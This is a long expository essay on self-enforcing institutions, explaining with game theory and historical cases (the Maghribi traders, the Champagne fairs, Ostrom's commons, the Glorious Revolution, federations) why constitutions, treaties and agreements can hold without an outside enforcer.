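# Self-enforcing institutions: why some agreements and constitutions hold without an outside enforcer

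## What makes an institution self-enforcing

An institution is self-enforcing when every party able to break it or leave it does better by keeping to it, given what that party expects the others to do. "Institution" here means the rules and settled practices under which people, firms or states deal with one another, not an organisation. Economists and political scientists apply the idea to constitutions, treaties, cartels and the unwritten customs of small communities. They contrast it with third-party enforcement, in which an outside authority, such as a state-backed court, punishes whoever breaks the rules. Commercial contracts mostly rest on third-party enforcement, but constitutions ultimately cannot, because the government that would enforce them is also the body that has to obey them. Treaties also lack an outside enforcer, because no world government stands above the states that sign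 them.

An enforcer must also be made to follow the rules, so adding one does not solve the problem of obedience. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for setting guards over their wives when the guards could not be trusted either. If each tier of guards needs another to watch it, the guards eventually run out. Hurwicz argued that the chain can instead close into a circle, in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches both guard 3 and the treasure. Or it can end with voters, who suffer from corrupt policing and can vote out the officials who supervise the police. He also described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. These officials were unelected, but they had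 reason to act because the arrests advanced their careers and shielded them from blame.

In the voters' case and the sting, the last guard needs no guard because doing the job is in that guard's own interest. The circle is less reliable. Hurwicz assumed that guards who watch each other behave honestly, but three guards could watch each other and still agree to split the treasure. He also allowed for "intervenors", people with power or standing whose own ethics rule out corruption, and he thought some judges were like this. Intervenors help, but an arrangement that depends on them can fail when someone less ethical takes office, so theorists look for arrangements that the parties keep out of self-interest.

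### Two games

The basic tool for this search is the Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two parties have an agreement. Each can cooperate by keeping to it, or defect by breaking the rules (openly or in secret) or leaving altogether. Four payoffs describe the situation, and two sets of numbers show how much the outcome depends on them.

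| Payoff to a party | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| T: it defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 2 |
| R: both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| P: both defect | 1 | 1 |
| S: it cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a party whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting (T) and 3 by cooperating (R). If the partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. A party's defection pressure is its immediate gain from defecting, before counting any later losses. Against a cooperating partner it equals T − R, which is 2 here. A promise does not remove this gain, so something else has to change the payoffs. The best-known candidate is repeated dealing, where a party that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation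 tomorrow.

The stag hunt differs only in T, which drops from 5 to 2. In the story, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters surround a deer that they will catch only if everyone stays at his post, but each could leave and catch a hare by himself. With two hunters, each does better by staying if the other stays (3 rather than 2) and by leaving if the other leaves (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both stay and one where both leave, and each hunter needs assurance that the other will stay.

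Let *p* be the probability that the other party cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so a party needs assurance that *p* is above one half for cooperation to be the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields 3*p* and defecting yields 4*p* + 1, so defecting is better however likely the other party is to cooperate. The economist John Wallis (2011) notes that social scientists usually cite the stag hunt alongside the free-rider problem as an example of conflict between individual and group interests. But the problems differ in practice, because parties in a stag hunt may need only a public commitment or a look at what the others are doing, while parties in a prisoner's dilemma can watch each other perfectly and still defect.

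### Rules on paper and rules in use

One tradition, associated with the economic historian Douglass North, treats an institution as the rules of the game: constitutions, statutes and bylaws, plus informal norms. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, point out that this approach treats enforcement separately, as a cost to add once the rules exist. Their example is the economist Yoram Barzel's theory of the state, in which people who want a ruler to keep order first equip themselves to overthrow him collectively if he turns predator. Barzel says he simply assumes such arrangements work, which leaves unexplained why people would actually join in overthrowing the ruler.

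The rival tradition treats the institution as the equilibrium itself. In an early example from David Hume, writing in the eighteenth century, two men rowing a boat keep stroke without having promised each other anything, because each has reason to pull as long as the other does. The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that people follow, expect others to follow, and prefer to follow if others do, where a different regularity could have served instead. Driving on the right is the standard example. Greif and Kingston point out that a law requiring women to drive on the right and men on the left would be ignored, because nobody would want to act on the expectations it created.

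The political scientist Randall Calvert took this view furthest. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, quotes him as saying that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", only rational behaviour that depends on what people expect of each other. Shepsle's example is a children's baseball game beside a creek. When the ball rolls into the water, the children let the runner advance one base. Then the boy who owns the bat and ball wants it to count as a home run. If he can get his way by threatening to go home, the one-base rule was never an equilibrium.

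Equilibrium behaviour often differs from what written rules require. Greif and Kingston describe highways in Massachusetts with a legal limit of 65 mph, where police sometimes stop cars doing 85 and never stop cars doing 68. Someone who thinks of institutions as rules can say that an informal limit of 75 must be in force, but this labels the behaviour without explaining it. On the equilibrium view, the police are players too, so the same account must explain why they stop some cars and ignore others, and why drivers slow down.

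Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objects that defining a class of things is a different task from analysing how they work. He has a point, and how we define "institution" matters little. We can call the speed limit an institution and still ask whether anyone has a reason to obey it.

It is hard to explain what makes a constitution self-enforcing. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would accept constitutional limits on fighting a war that he and most of the country believe to be vital. If the courts would stop him, as lawyers tend to answer, one still has to explain why, in a phrase Levinson borrows from Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". The same puzzle applies to the offices themselves, since neither the presidency nor the court exists unless people already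 accept the document that creates it. James Madison, the chief designer of the American constitution, feared that lists of rights would prove mere "parchment barriers". He relied instead on dividing power so that decisions would fall to people with an interest in making them well. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why rules about the division of power should be harder to ignore than rules about rights.

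Levinson's answer relies heavily on coordination. A working government is worth a great deal to nearly everyone, replacing it is risky, and everybody already knows the existing constitution. Parties, lobbies and lawyers also build their organisations around it and would lose that investment if it were replaced. He finds support in the way Americans use the text. They follow it to the letter on the minimum age of a president or the date a term ends, where having an agreed answer matters more than which answer it is. When the stakes rise, judges and politicians read it loosely or find a way round it. Lincoln, for example, put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his office. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma would predict roughly this pattern. People can use a text to predict what others will do, which solves the stag hunt, but the text does little by itself to reduce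 a large gain from defecting, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Four tests of increasing strength

Calling an institution self-enforcing can therefore mean several things, some much harder to satisfy than others:

1. No single party gains by deviating while the others comply.
2. No group of parties gains by deviating together.
3. The punishments are credible, meaning that those who have to inflict them would still want to when the time came.
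4. The arrangement survives shocks, so that it still meets the requirements above after power, wealth, technology or membership has changed.

The single-party test is the definition of equilibrium, but people often apply it too leniently. Hurwicz rejected the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because the usual proof compares a party's equilibrium move only with its other *legal* moves. It leaves out moves such as bribing an official or ignoring a verdict. Keeping the rules has to be an equilibrium of what he called the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal. He thought it unreasonable to require that obeying the law be the best choice whatever everyone else did, since even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from obeying when all the others cheat. The definition therefore includes expectations about what others will do.

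A group may still overturn a set of rules that no one can profitably break alone. In 1890 the minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer the roll call, which denied the House a quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to count the silent members as present. No rule allowed this, but a majority backed him, and within weeks the House had written the practice into its rules. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, use the episode to argue for a more realistic picture of rules. They treat an institution as the full tree of moves that players could physically make, with some branches removed. A player breaks a rule by taking one of the removed branches. On their account, rules last as long as no decisive coalition is both willing and able to replace them. Without his majority, Reed would have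 been risking his job. Hurwicz's circle of guards has the same weakness, because two guards can check a third who steals, but no one can check all three if they steal together.

Whether a threat of punishment is credible is a separate matter from the size of the group. The guardian problem applies to punishers too, since they need a reason to carry out the threat. Suppose three states promise to stop trading with any one of them that defects. The threat may keep all three in line for years because it is never tested. But if an embargo would cost the two loyal states more than they could hope to recover from it, they would rather settle after a defection, and a state that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

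Shocks are the hardest test of a self-enforcing institution, and equilibrium analysis handles them worst. Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, observe that rational-choice accounts often assume change comes from outside the institution and happens in jumps. Slow decay from within doesn't fit that assumption well. Greif and Kingston give a fuller set of conditions for an institution to perpetuate itself: what people observe must confirm their beliefs, the results must not weaken the reasons for complying, and newcomers must learn the same expectations. Institutions can also become more secure over time because, as Levinson argues, people's investments around them tend to grow the longer they last. Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast include the capacity to revise rules after a shock among their conditions for a stable constitution.

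### Stability without mutual benefit

An arrangement can pass all four tests and still leave some of its members worse off than if nobody had founded it. The political scientist Terry Moe illustrates this in *Power and Political Institutions* with a robber who makes his victim choose between his money and his life. The victim is right to hand over the money given those two options, and an economist could call this a voluntary exchange. He is still worse off than before, because the robber has taken away the option of keeping both.

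Moe thinks many institutions get their members in a similar way, and he draws on Lloyd Gruber's study of two international agreements. In Gruber's account, the United States and Canada led the creation of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Germany and France led that of the European Monetary System. Mexico would have preferred no trade agreement, and Italy and Britain would have preferred no monetary system, but they joined because being left outside was worse. Suppose a state's position is worth 4 before the bloc exists, 3 as a member and 1 as an outsider. Once the bloc exists, the state's best option is to join and stay, even though it is worse off than before. Moe concedes that other scholars may dispute Gruber's cases, since it is hard to calculate what each country could have expected under the alternatives.

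People can also use power to block better options. Creating an American government agency takes a strong coalition in Congress, but protecting one takes only enough well-placed allies to block a repeal. The agency can then outlive the bargain that created it, with supporters who were never part of that bargain. When that happens, it survives because those supporters can block a repeal, not because the founders still find their agreement worthwhile.

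Who counts as a party also matters. North and Weingast present the limits on royal power in seventeenth-century England as a deal that suited both sides, because a king whose power was limited could credibly promise to repay his loans. Moe replies that the kings fought those limits until violence and revolution settled the issue, and that ordinary people had no part in the deal.

Moe's objection does not refute the equilibrium reasoning, and Moe does not claim that it does. The robber's victim does comply, and a state that would lose by leaving a bloc is likely to stay. But the objection shows that stability alone does not establish consent, mutual benefit or justice. A party stays when membership is worth more to it than its best remaining alternative. Founders can bring that about by making membership better or by making the alternatives worse, and an observer cannot tell which they did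 just from seeing that everyone stays.

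## Punishment through repeated dealings

The threat of losing a partner's future cooperation outweighs the immediate gain from defecting only if a party cares enough about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. The discount factor can also include the risk that the relationship will end. If a party values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a one-in-three chance that the relationship will end before then, its effective discount factor is 0.6.

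### How patient the parties must be

The simplest and harshest threat is what game theorists call the grim trigger. Both parties cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

A party that keeps cooperating gets R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A party that defects gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth

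T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The numerator is the defection pressure, and the denominator is the drop in the defector's payoff once the punishment starts. Players therefore need more patience when the immediate gain is larger and less when the punishment is harsher.

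This calculation assumes that the partner notices at once. Suppose instead that a defection goes unnoticed for *k* periods, counting the one in which it begins. The defector now collects T in each of those periods and P afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

The same rearrangement gives δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is the earlier condition with δᵏ in place of δ.

| Periods before the partner reacts (*k*) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
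|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

For a party with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the threat deters cheating if it would be discovered within six years, but not if discovery would take seven.

### Why repetition permits so many outcomes

Patience makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. If the parties are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, provided each party gets more than it could guarantee itself however badly the others treated it. With three or more parties, the theorem also requires, roughly, that the group can reward or punish members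 separately.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a party can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Suppose A and B settle into a pattern in which B always cooperates and A defects every second period. A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. If B ever refuses, both defect for good and B gets 1. With a discount factor of 0.85, both do better by keeping to the pattern. The lopsided pattern is therefore an equilibrium, as are equal cooperation and defection by both sides in every period. B's position resembles that of the weaker states in Moe's account of international blocs.

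The theorem therefore predicts very little about which outcome will occur. That depends on history, bargaining power and what people expect of each other. Someone who argues that an agreement will last because the parties deal with each other repeatedly has shown only that good behaviour could be stable. They still have to explain why the parties would expect it of each other.

Much of Fudenberg and Maskin's work dealt with making the punishments credible. Under an older approach, anyone who failed to punish would be punished, as would anyone who failed to inflict that second punishment, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example in which the punisher loses 2 a period, more than the offender does, so each threatened punishment has to be more severe than the one before. But parties who discount the future care little about distant periods, so lengthening a punishment adds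 less and less to its severity, and eventually no punishment is severe enough. For two parties, they proposed that each hold the other to the lowest payoff it could be forced to accept for a fixed time, then return to cooperation. If either stopped punishing early, the fixed time would start again. For larger groups, they added a small permanent bonus for the members who had carried out the punishment.

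### Punishments that everyone would rather cancel

The grim trigger passes the usual test of credibility, since a party gains nothing by cooperating alone while its partner defects. But after a defection, the parties face endless payoffs of 1 each, and they could both do better by agreeing to forget it and return to 3 each. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that the threat is inconsistent, because parties who believe that cooperation can last have no good reason to abandon it forever after one of them cheats once. Yet a party that expects to be forgiven has no reason to cooperate.

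A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the punishers would not prefer to cancel it when the time comes. Farrell and Maskin defined a weak and a strong form of this idea. In the weak form, the parties' plan never leads to a situation that both would swap for another situation within the same plan. The strong form also rules out situations that both would swap for one in any other plan that meets the weak form. Some games have no plan that meets the strong form.

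The prisoner's dilemma does have such a plan. After cheating, the offender does penance by cooperating for a while as the victim defects. The victim gets 5 a period instead of the usual 3, and so has no reason to end the penance early. With one period of penance, the offender gains 2 from cheating and later loses 3δ, so the threat works if δ is at least two thirds. Two periods lower the requirement to about 0.58. Three raise it to about 0.69, because with a lower δ the offender would rather defect for good than complete the penance.

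Renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. Farrell and Maskin looked at two firms that share a market and collude to earn the full monopoly profit. For the arrangement to survive renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and nearly a third if they compete on price. A firm with a smaller share has little to lose, and the punishments that would still hurt it also hurt its partner. In 2019, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in one step of the general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions (*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*).

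Penance also requires that the victim can profit from the punishment. The victim would not profit from the costly embargo in the earlier example of three trading states. Farrell and Maskin also doubted that their definitions suit groups of three or more, where some members could make a new deal without the others.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

In the cases so far, each party learned exactly what the other did, even if late. In practice the evidence is often ambiguous. People in a fishing village can see that the catch has fallen, but they cannot tell whether someone overfished or the fish moved.

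Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled the problem with a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep the price high. Members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces but also if customers want less. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before limiting production again.

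In this equilibrium, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, but they fight anyway because letting low prices pass would make overproducing safe, and the cartel would collapse. Green and Porter used this result to argue that recurrent price wars could equally be part of a working cartel, against a common view in competition policy that they show firms repeatedly trying and failing to collude.

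The prisoner's dilemma can show how much such mistakes reduce payoffs. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that the parties see only a signal, which looks bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 60% of the time when one defects. If the first bad signal ends cooperation for good, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the average payoff (weighted by the discount factor) falls from 3 to about 2.05. If a bad signal suspends cooperation for four periods, the average is about 2.53. A three-period suspension would reduce the payoff less, but it is slightly too short to deter cheating. The grim trigger is therefore wasteful when evidence is poor, and a well-designed punishment lasts only about as long as it must to deter cheating.

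A group can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Green and Porter note that a cartel in this position does best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would. It earns less in good times but needs fewer and shorter price wars.

Their model fits only some industries. It assumes that firms sell identical goods and cannot tell which of them cheated, so they have to punish everyone, including themselves. Where firms divide a market by territory, they can easily identify a rival who poaches and retaliate against it alone. This threat deters poaching, so an outsider sees neither poaching nor retaliation.

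### When the same two parties rarely meet

Everything above assumes that the victim will be able to punish the offender. A merchant who sends goods abroad with an agent he may never hire again has no such power. But other merchants might refuse to hire a dishonest agent, which would put all his future income at risk.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, found this arrangement among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. In his account, they formed a coalition whose members hired agents from among themselves, shared news of how agents behaved, and shunned any agent who had cheated a member.

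Greif uses wages to explain why a merchant would join a boycott over someone else's loss. An agent with a clean record expects many future jobs and would lose them all by stealing, so a modest wage is enough to keep him honest. A merchant would have to pay a shunned agent more, because that agent has no future jobs to lose. Each merchant therefore saves money by hiring honest agents, so the boycott doesn't depend on public spirit. Merchants would gain nothing by cancelling it, which also makes it less vulnerable to renegotiation than a punishment that hurts the punishers.

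Historians dispute whether the Maghribis traded this way. The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012) that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed. They found that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agency agreements, and that only some of the traders belonged to a web of trusted associates. Greif had answered an earlier version of their paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), objecting that many of the legal actions they cited had nothing to do with trade. In a second reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he maintained that reputation across the whole group was particularly important to the Maghribis, while Genoese traders relied more on courts and on reputation within pairs of traders.

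The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that trusted associates did some of the enforcing, and Greif accepts that courts and reputation both generally matter. It remains unclear whether the whole community acted together to punish cheats, as the theory requires. The wage argument is logically sound, but the Maghribis are weak evidence that a boycott alone can support long-distance trade.

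News also spreads poorly in a large community. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how reputation could work among merchants who seldom met the same partner twice and could not practically keep track of everyone. They studied the fairs of Champagne in northern France, a hub of European trade in the thirteenth century, and the "law merchant", the commercial customs that judges applied there.

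In their model, a trader pays a judge a small fee before each deal to learn whether the other trader has any unpaid judgments. If he is cheated, he can bring a complaint only if he made this enquiry first. The judge may award damages but has no power to collect them. Instead, the judge records any trader who refuses to pay, and future partners who ask will learn of it and punish him by refusing to deal honestly with him. Traders pay for the information because they lose their right to complain without it, and offenders pay damages because a bad record would cost them more.

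Edwards and Ogilvie contest this history too. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, Champagne is a case of third-party enforcement. The model would still explain how a cheap public record can replace thousands of individual memories, but it would need a different example.

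### Shared forests, fisheries and pastures

Better evidence comes from communities that share a natural resource. Each user gains by taking more than a fair share, and all of them lose if everyone does so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed such resources for a long time with others that had failed, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles that marked the lasting ones:

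1. Clear boundaries settle who may use the resource and how far it extends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors keep watch, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
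6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government lets users organise and make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups sit within larger ones.

Several of these principles fit the theory closely. Boundaries keep out strangers who have no future in the group to lose. Monitoring shortens the time that cheating goes unnoticed, and making monitors accountable addresses the problem of who watches the monitors. Small first penalties make sense if some apparent offences are mistakes, because expelling members at the first sign of trouble would soon wreck cooperation. The seventh principle is a reminder that although these communities enforce their own rules, a government can destroy the arrangement by overriding them.

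Ostrom drew her principles from a limited set of cases, so they needed a wider test. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated the principles, and concluded that the evidence supported them well. (A working paper from the year before, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, had covered 112 studies.) The 2010 review also split the first, second and fourth principles into two parts each, making eleven in all. For instance, it separates the boundaries of the user group from those of the resource, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource's condition.

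The review offers broader support than either of the medieval cases. It gives good reason to expect these features to accompany success, but weaker reason to think a failing community could rescue itself by copying them, because communities that cooperate well for other reasons may also find it easier to appoint monitors and hold meetings.

### What defeats the threat

A known last round can prevent cooperation from the start. Suppose two parties know that their agreement will expire after ten years. In the tenth year there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Because cooperating in the ninth year cannot change that, both defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

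People often cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed but large, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge, citing both anecdotes and experiments. One explanation is that neither side is quite sure the other is purely calculating. If there is a small chance that a partner will keep cooperating until betrayed, even a calculating player benefits from cooperating until near the end. However, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of irrationality assumed can produce the same vast range of outcomes as the folk theorem, so the explanation predicts little unless one knows which kind to expect. It is safer to leave the end date open, because parties who think another round is likely still have future cooperation to lose.

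Slow detection also weakens an agreement, though less visibly, and so does a slow response. If members need two years to discover cheating and three more to agree on a response, the defector gains for five years, and with the payoffs above the required discount factor is 0.87. Poor evidence makes the problem worse, because members must either act on the first suspicious sign and punish innocent parties or wait for proof and give cheaters more time.

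The third danger is a single gain so large that later losses cannot outweigh it. With δ = 0.9, the grim trigger reduces a defector's payoff by 2 in each later period, a loss worth 18 today. That outweighs the ordinary gain of 2, but it will not deter a party that could gain 20. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied a mild form of this problem in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). When demand is high, a cartel member that undercuts the others can win an unusually large amount of business, so the temptation to cheat is often greatest in good times. The cartel can survive by lowering its own price during a boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting.

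That remedy fails if the defector can put itself beyond punishment. A firm might drive its rivals out of business, or a state might gain a decisive military lead before the others can respond. Such a defection is called a breakout, and it is also a concern for agreements to limit AI. The defector is not deterred by the loss of cooperation, because it expects to be better off in every later period than under the agreement. Patience supports cooperation elsewhere in the theory, but here it makes defection more attractive, because a patient party puts more weight on the lasting advantage.

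## Coordinated resistance to rulers who break the rules

Citizens can hold a ruler to the rules only if enough of them resist at the same time. A cheated trader can stop dealing with the cheat on their own, but a citizen who refuses to pay taxes while everyone else pays goes to prison. A clever ruler will try to prevent joint resistance by treating some citizens better than others. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem as a game.

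### A ruler and two groups

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested a version of Weingast's game. The ruler decides whether to respect the rights of two groups, A and B. Each group then decides whether to resist or acquiesce, without knowing the other's choice. The ruler loses power only if both resist. The payoffs below are listed in the order ruler, A, B. A violation takes 6 from its victim, but half of that is wasted, so the ruler gains only 3. A ruler who attacks one group passes 1 of those 3 to the other.

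| The ruler's choice | Both groups acquiesce | Both groups resist |
|---|---|---|
| Respect both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Attack A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Attack both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

Resisting costs a group 1, and a group that resists alone pays this cost and changes nothing.

If the ruler attacks both groups, the groups face a stag hunt. Each gets 7 if they resist together, 2 if it acquiesces and 1 if it resists alone, so resisting is better if the other group is more than one-sixth likely to join in. Attacking A and paying B is much safer for the ruler. B gets 9 by acquiescing, but if it resists, it gets 8 if A acquiesces and 7 if A resists too. B therefore acquiesces whatever A does, and A has no reason to resist alone. The ruler gets 8, compared with 6 for respecting both groups, although the combined payoff of all three parties falls from 22 to 19. If they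 play only once, there is no equilibrium in which the ruler respects both groups.

Repetition gives B a reason to refuse the bribe, because B could be the next victim. In Weingast's equilibrium, each group resists every violation, including those that benefit it, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever acquiesces, the ruler attacks both from then on and neither resists. B can therefore take 9 now and 2 in every later period, or resist for 7 now and 8 in every later period. Resisting is at least as good when

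7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4. Even fairly impatient groups meet this condition. A ruler who expects both to resist does better by respecting their rights, so the groups never have to carry out the threat.

Permanent abuse is also an equilibrium, however patient everyone is. Suppose the ruler attacks A in every period, whatever has happened before, and the groups resist only when the ruler attacks both. A gains nothing by resisting alone, B would lose by helping A, and the ruler gets more by attacking A than by respecting both groups. The payoffs are the same as before, and only the parties' expectations of one another differ.

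The threat that sustains the good equilibrium also has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin found in the grim trigger. Once B has taken a bribe, both groups would rather drop the punishment and resist together than accept a payoff of 2 each forever.

### What a written limit adds

Citizens have difficulty reaching the better equilibrium when they disagree about their rights. One group may regard a tax as robbery while another sees it as ordinary government. If each group resists only what it considers a violation, the ruler can pick measures that only one of them will oppose. Weingast argued that citizens are unlikely to overcome such differences without some device to coordinate them. A constitution, or a pact between the leaders of rival groups, can set limits on the ruler that everyone agrees to defend, even if no group would have chosen exactly those limits.

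Such a line is a focal point, a publicly known rule or event that many people can use at once to know when to act together. It has to be common knowledge, so everyone must know the rule, know that others know it, and so on. If a ruler privately made the same promise to each of two groups, the promise would give neither group any reason to expect help from the other. Mittal and Weingast's consensus condition requires citizens to share such focal points. Their limit condition concerns how much those able to overthrow a constitution stand to lose under it.

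The people who have to coordinate may also be the police officers, soldiers and tax collectors a ruler needs to carry out orders. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), argue that well-known legal limits shape what these administrators expect of each other. An officer is safer refusing an illegal order if colleagues are likely to refuse too. Publicising human rights laws could therefore improve a government's behaviour by changing those expectations. This partly answers Levinson's question about why people with guns submit to courts, because they also have to coordinate, and they can all learn at once from a court ruling that an order is illegal.

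### Elections as a public signal

In Weingast's game, both groups see exactly what the ruler did. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), by the political scientist James Fearon, assumes more realistically that people have different information about how well a government performs. A farmer may know that officials have stolen the money for local roads without knowing whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Many people can be ready to protest against a bad ruler but stay home because they don't know how many others are ready.

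Elections combine these scattered observations into one public count, and the electoral calendar gives everyone the same occasion to act. Citizens who cannot agree on when a government has become bad enough to overthrow can still agree to rebel if the ruler cancels an election or openly rigs it. A ruler who fears such a rebellion will hold the election and leave office after losing it.

In Fearon's account, regular elections on known dates give people a clear test of whether a ruler has crossed Weingast's shared limit. Everyone can see when election day passes without a vote, whereas people may disagree about whether a search was "unreasonable". The test works less well if the ruler cheats subtly, but Fearon showed that organisations that can detect and announce fraud, such as independent election monitors, can make the threat of protest effective again. A defeated government that controls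 the army may still prefer to fight, so losers also need something to gain by following the rules.

### England after 1688

Weingast used England's Glorious Revolution as an example. In the early 1680s, Charles II worked with one party, the Tories, against their rivals, the Whigs, who wanted to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne. The Crown rewrote town charters to weaken the Whigs in Parliament, which benefited the Tories. After James became king in 1685, he turned on the Tories too. In terms of the game, the Crown had moved from attacking one group to attacking both. Leaders of both parties then backed an invasion by James's son-in-law, William of Orange, and James fled. The settlement of 1689 listed things a king could not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent, and so gave both parties the same limits to defend.

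North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that these limits made the Crown a more reliable borrower. Earlier kings forced subjects to lend them money and sometimes failed to repay on time. After the Revolution, a king who wanted to default would have to defy a Parliament that controlled taxation and had just helped replace his predecessor. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term government loans fell from about 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

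Economic historians disagree about how much of this the Revolution caused. The political scientist Gary Cox (2012) reviews the dispute in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, Gregory Clark, and Peter Murrell found no sharp change in interest rates, the protection of property rights and much else at the time of the Revolution. Dan Bogart, Cox and others found changes elsewhere, including in access to credit. Cox argues that the Revolution was a watershed but credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

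The fall in interest rates is weak evidence for North and Weingast's argument, since it took about four decades and much else changed in that time. The growth of the debt is stronger evidence, because lenders had to be willing to supply the money. But England was also at war with France for most of those nine years and needed to borrow far more than before.

Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, accept that 1688 changed England's institutions and that Parliament became supreme. They attribute this to a shift in the balance of power rather than to rewritten rules, and they deny that credible promises explain the Revolution's economic importance. Their argument weakens North and Weingast's account more than it weakens the game, because in the game a text matters only if it changes what people will resist. It also shows that the game is hard to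 test on a single country, since a king might obey Parliament because of a new focal point or because Parliament had become stronger. William also brought a Dutch army, so the overthrow of James is not a clear example of citizens enforcing limits by themselves.

### Federations

In a federation, the central government is in the ruler's position and the member states replace the groups. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, point out that a federation can fail in two ways. The centre may overpower the members, or the members may free-ride, leaving others to pay for shared benefits such as defence. Preventing one failure makes the other more likely, because a centre strong enough to make members pay is also strong enough to exploit them.

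They first work out when states can cooperate without a centre. In each period, each of *N* states decides whether to contribute 1 to a common project. Every unit contributed produces benefits worth θ, which all the states share equally. Because θ is greater than 1 but less than *N*, a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it gets back. If everyone stops contributing for good after one state shirks, cooperation holds when

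δ ≥ (*N* − θ)/(θ(*N* − 1)).

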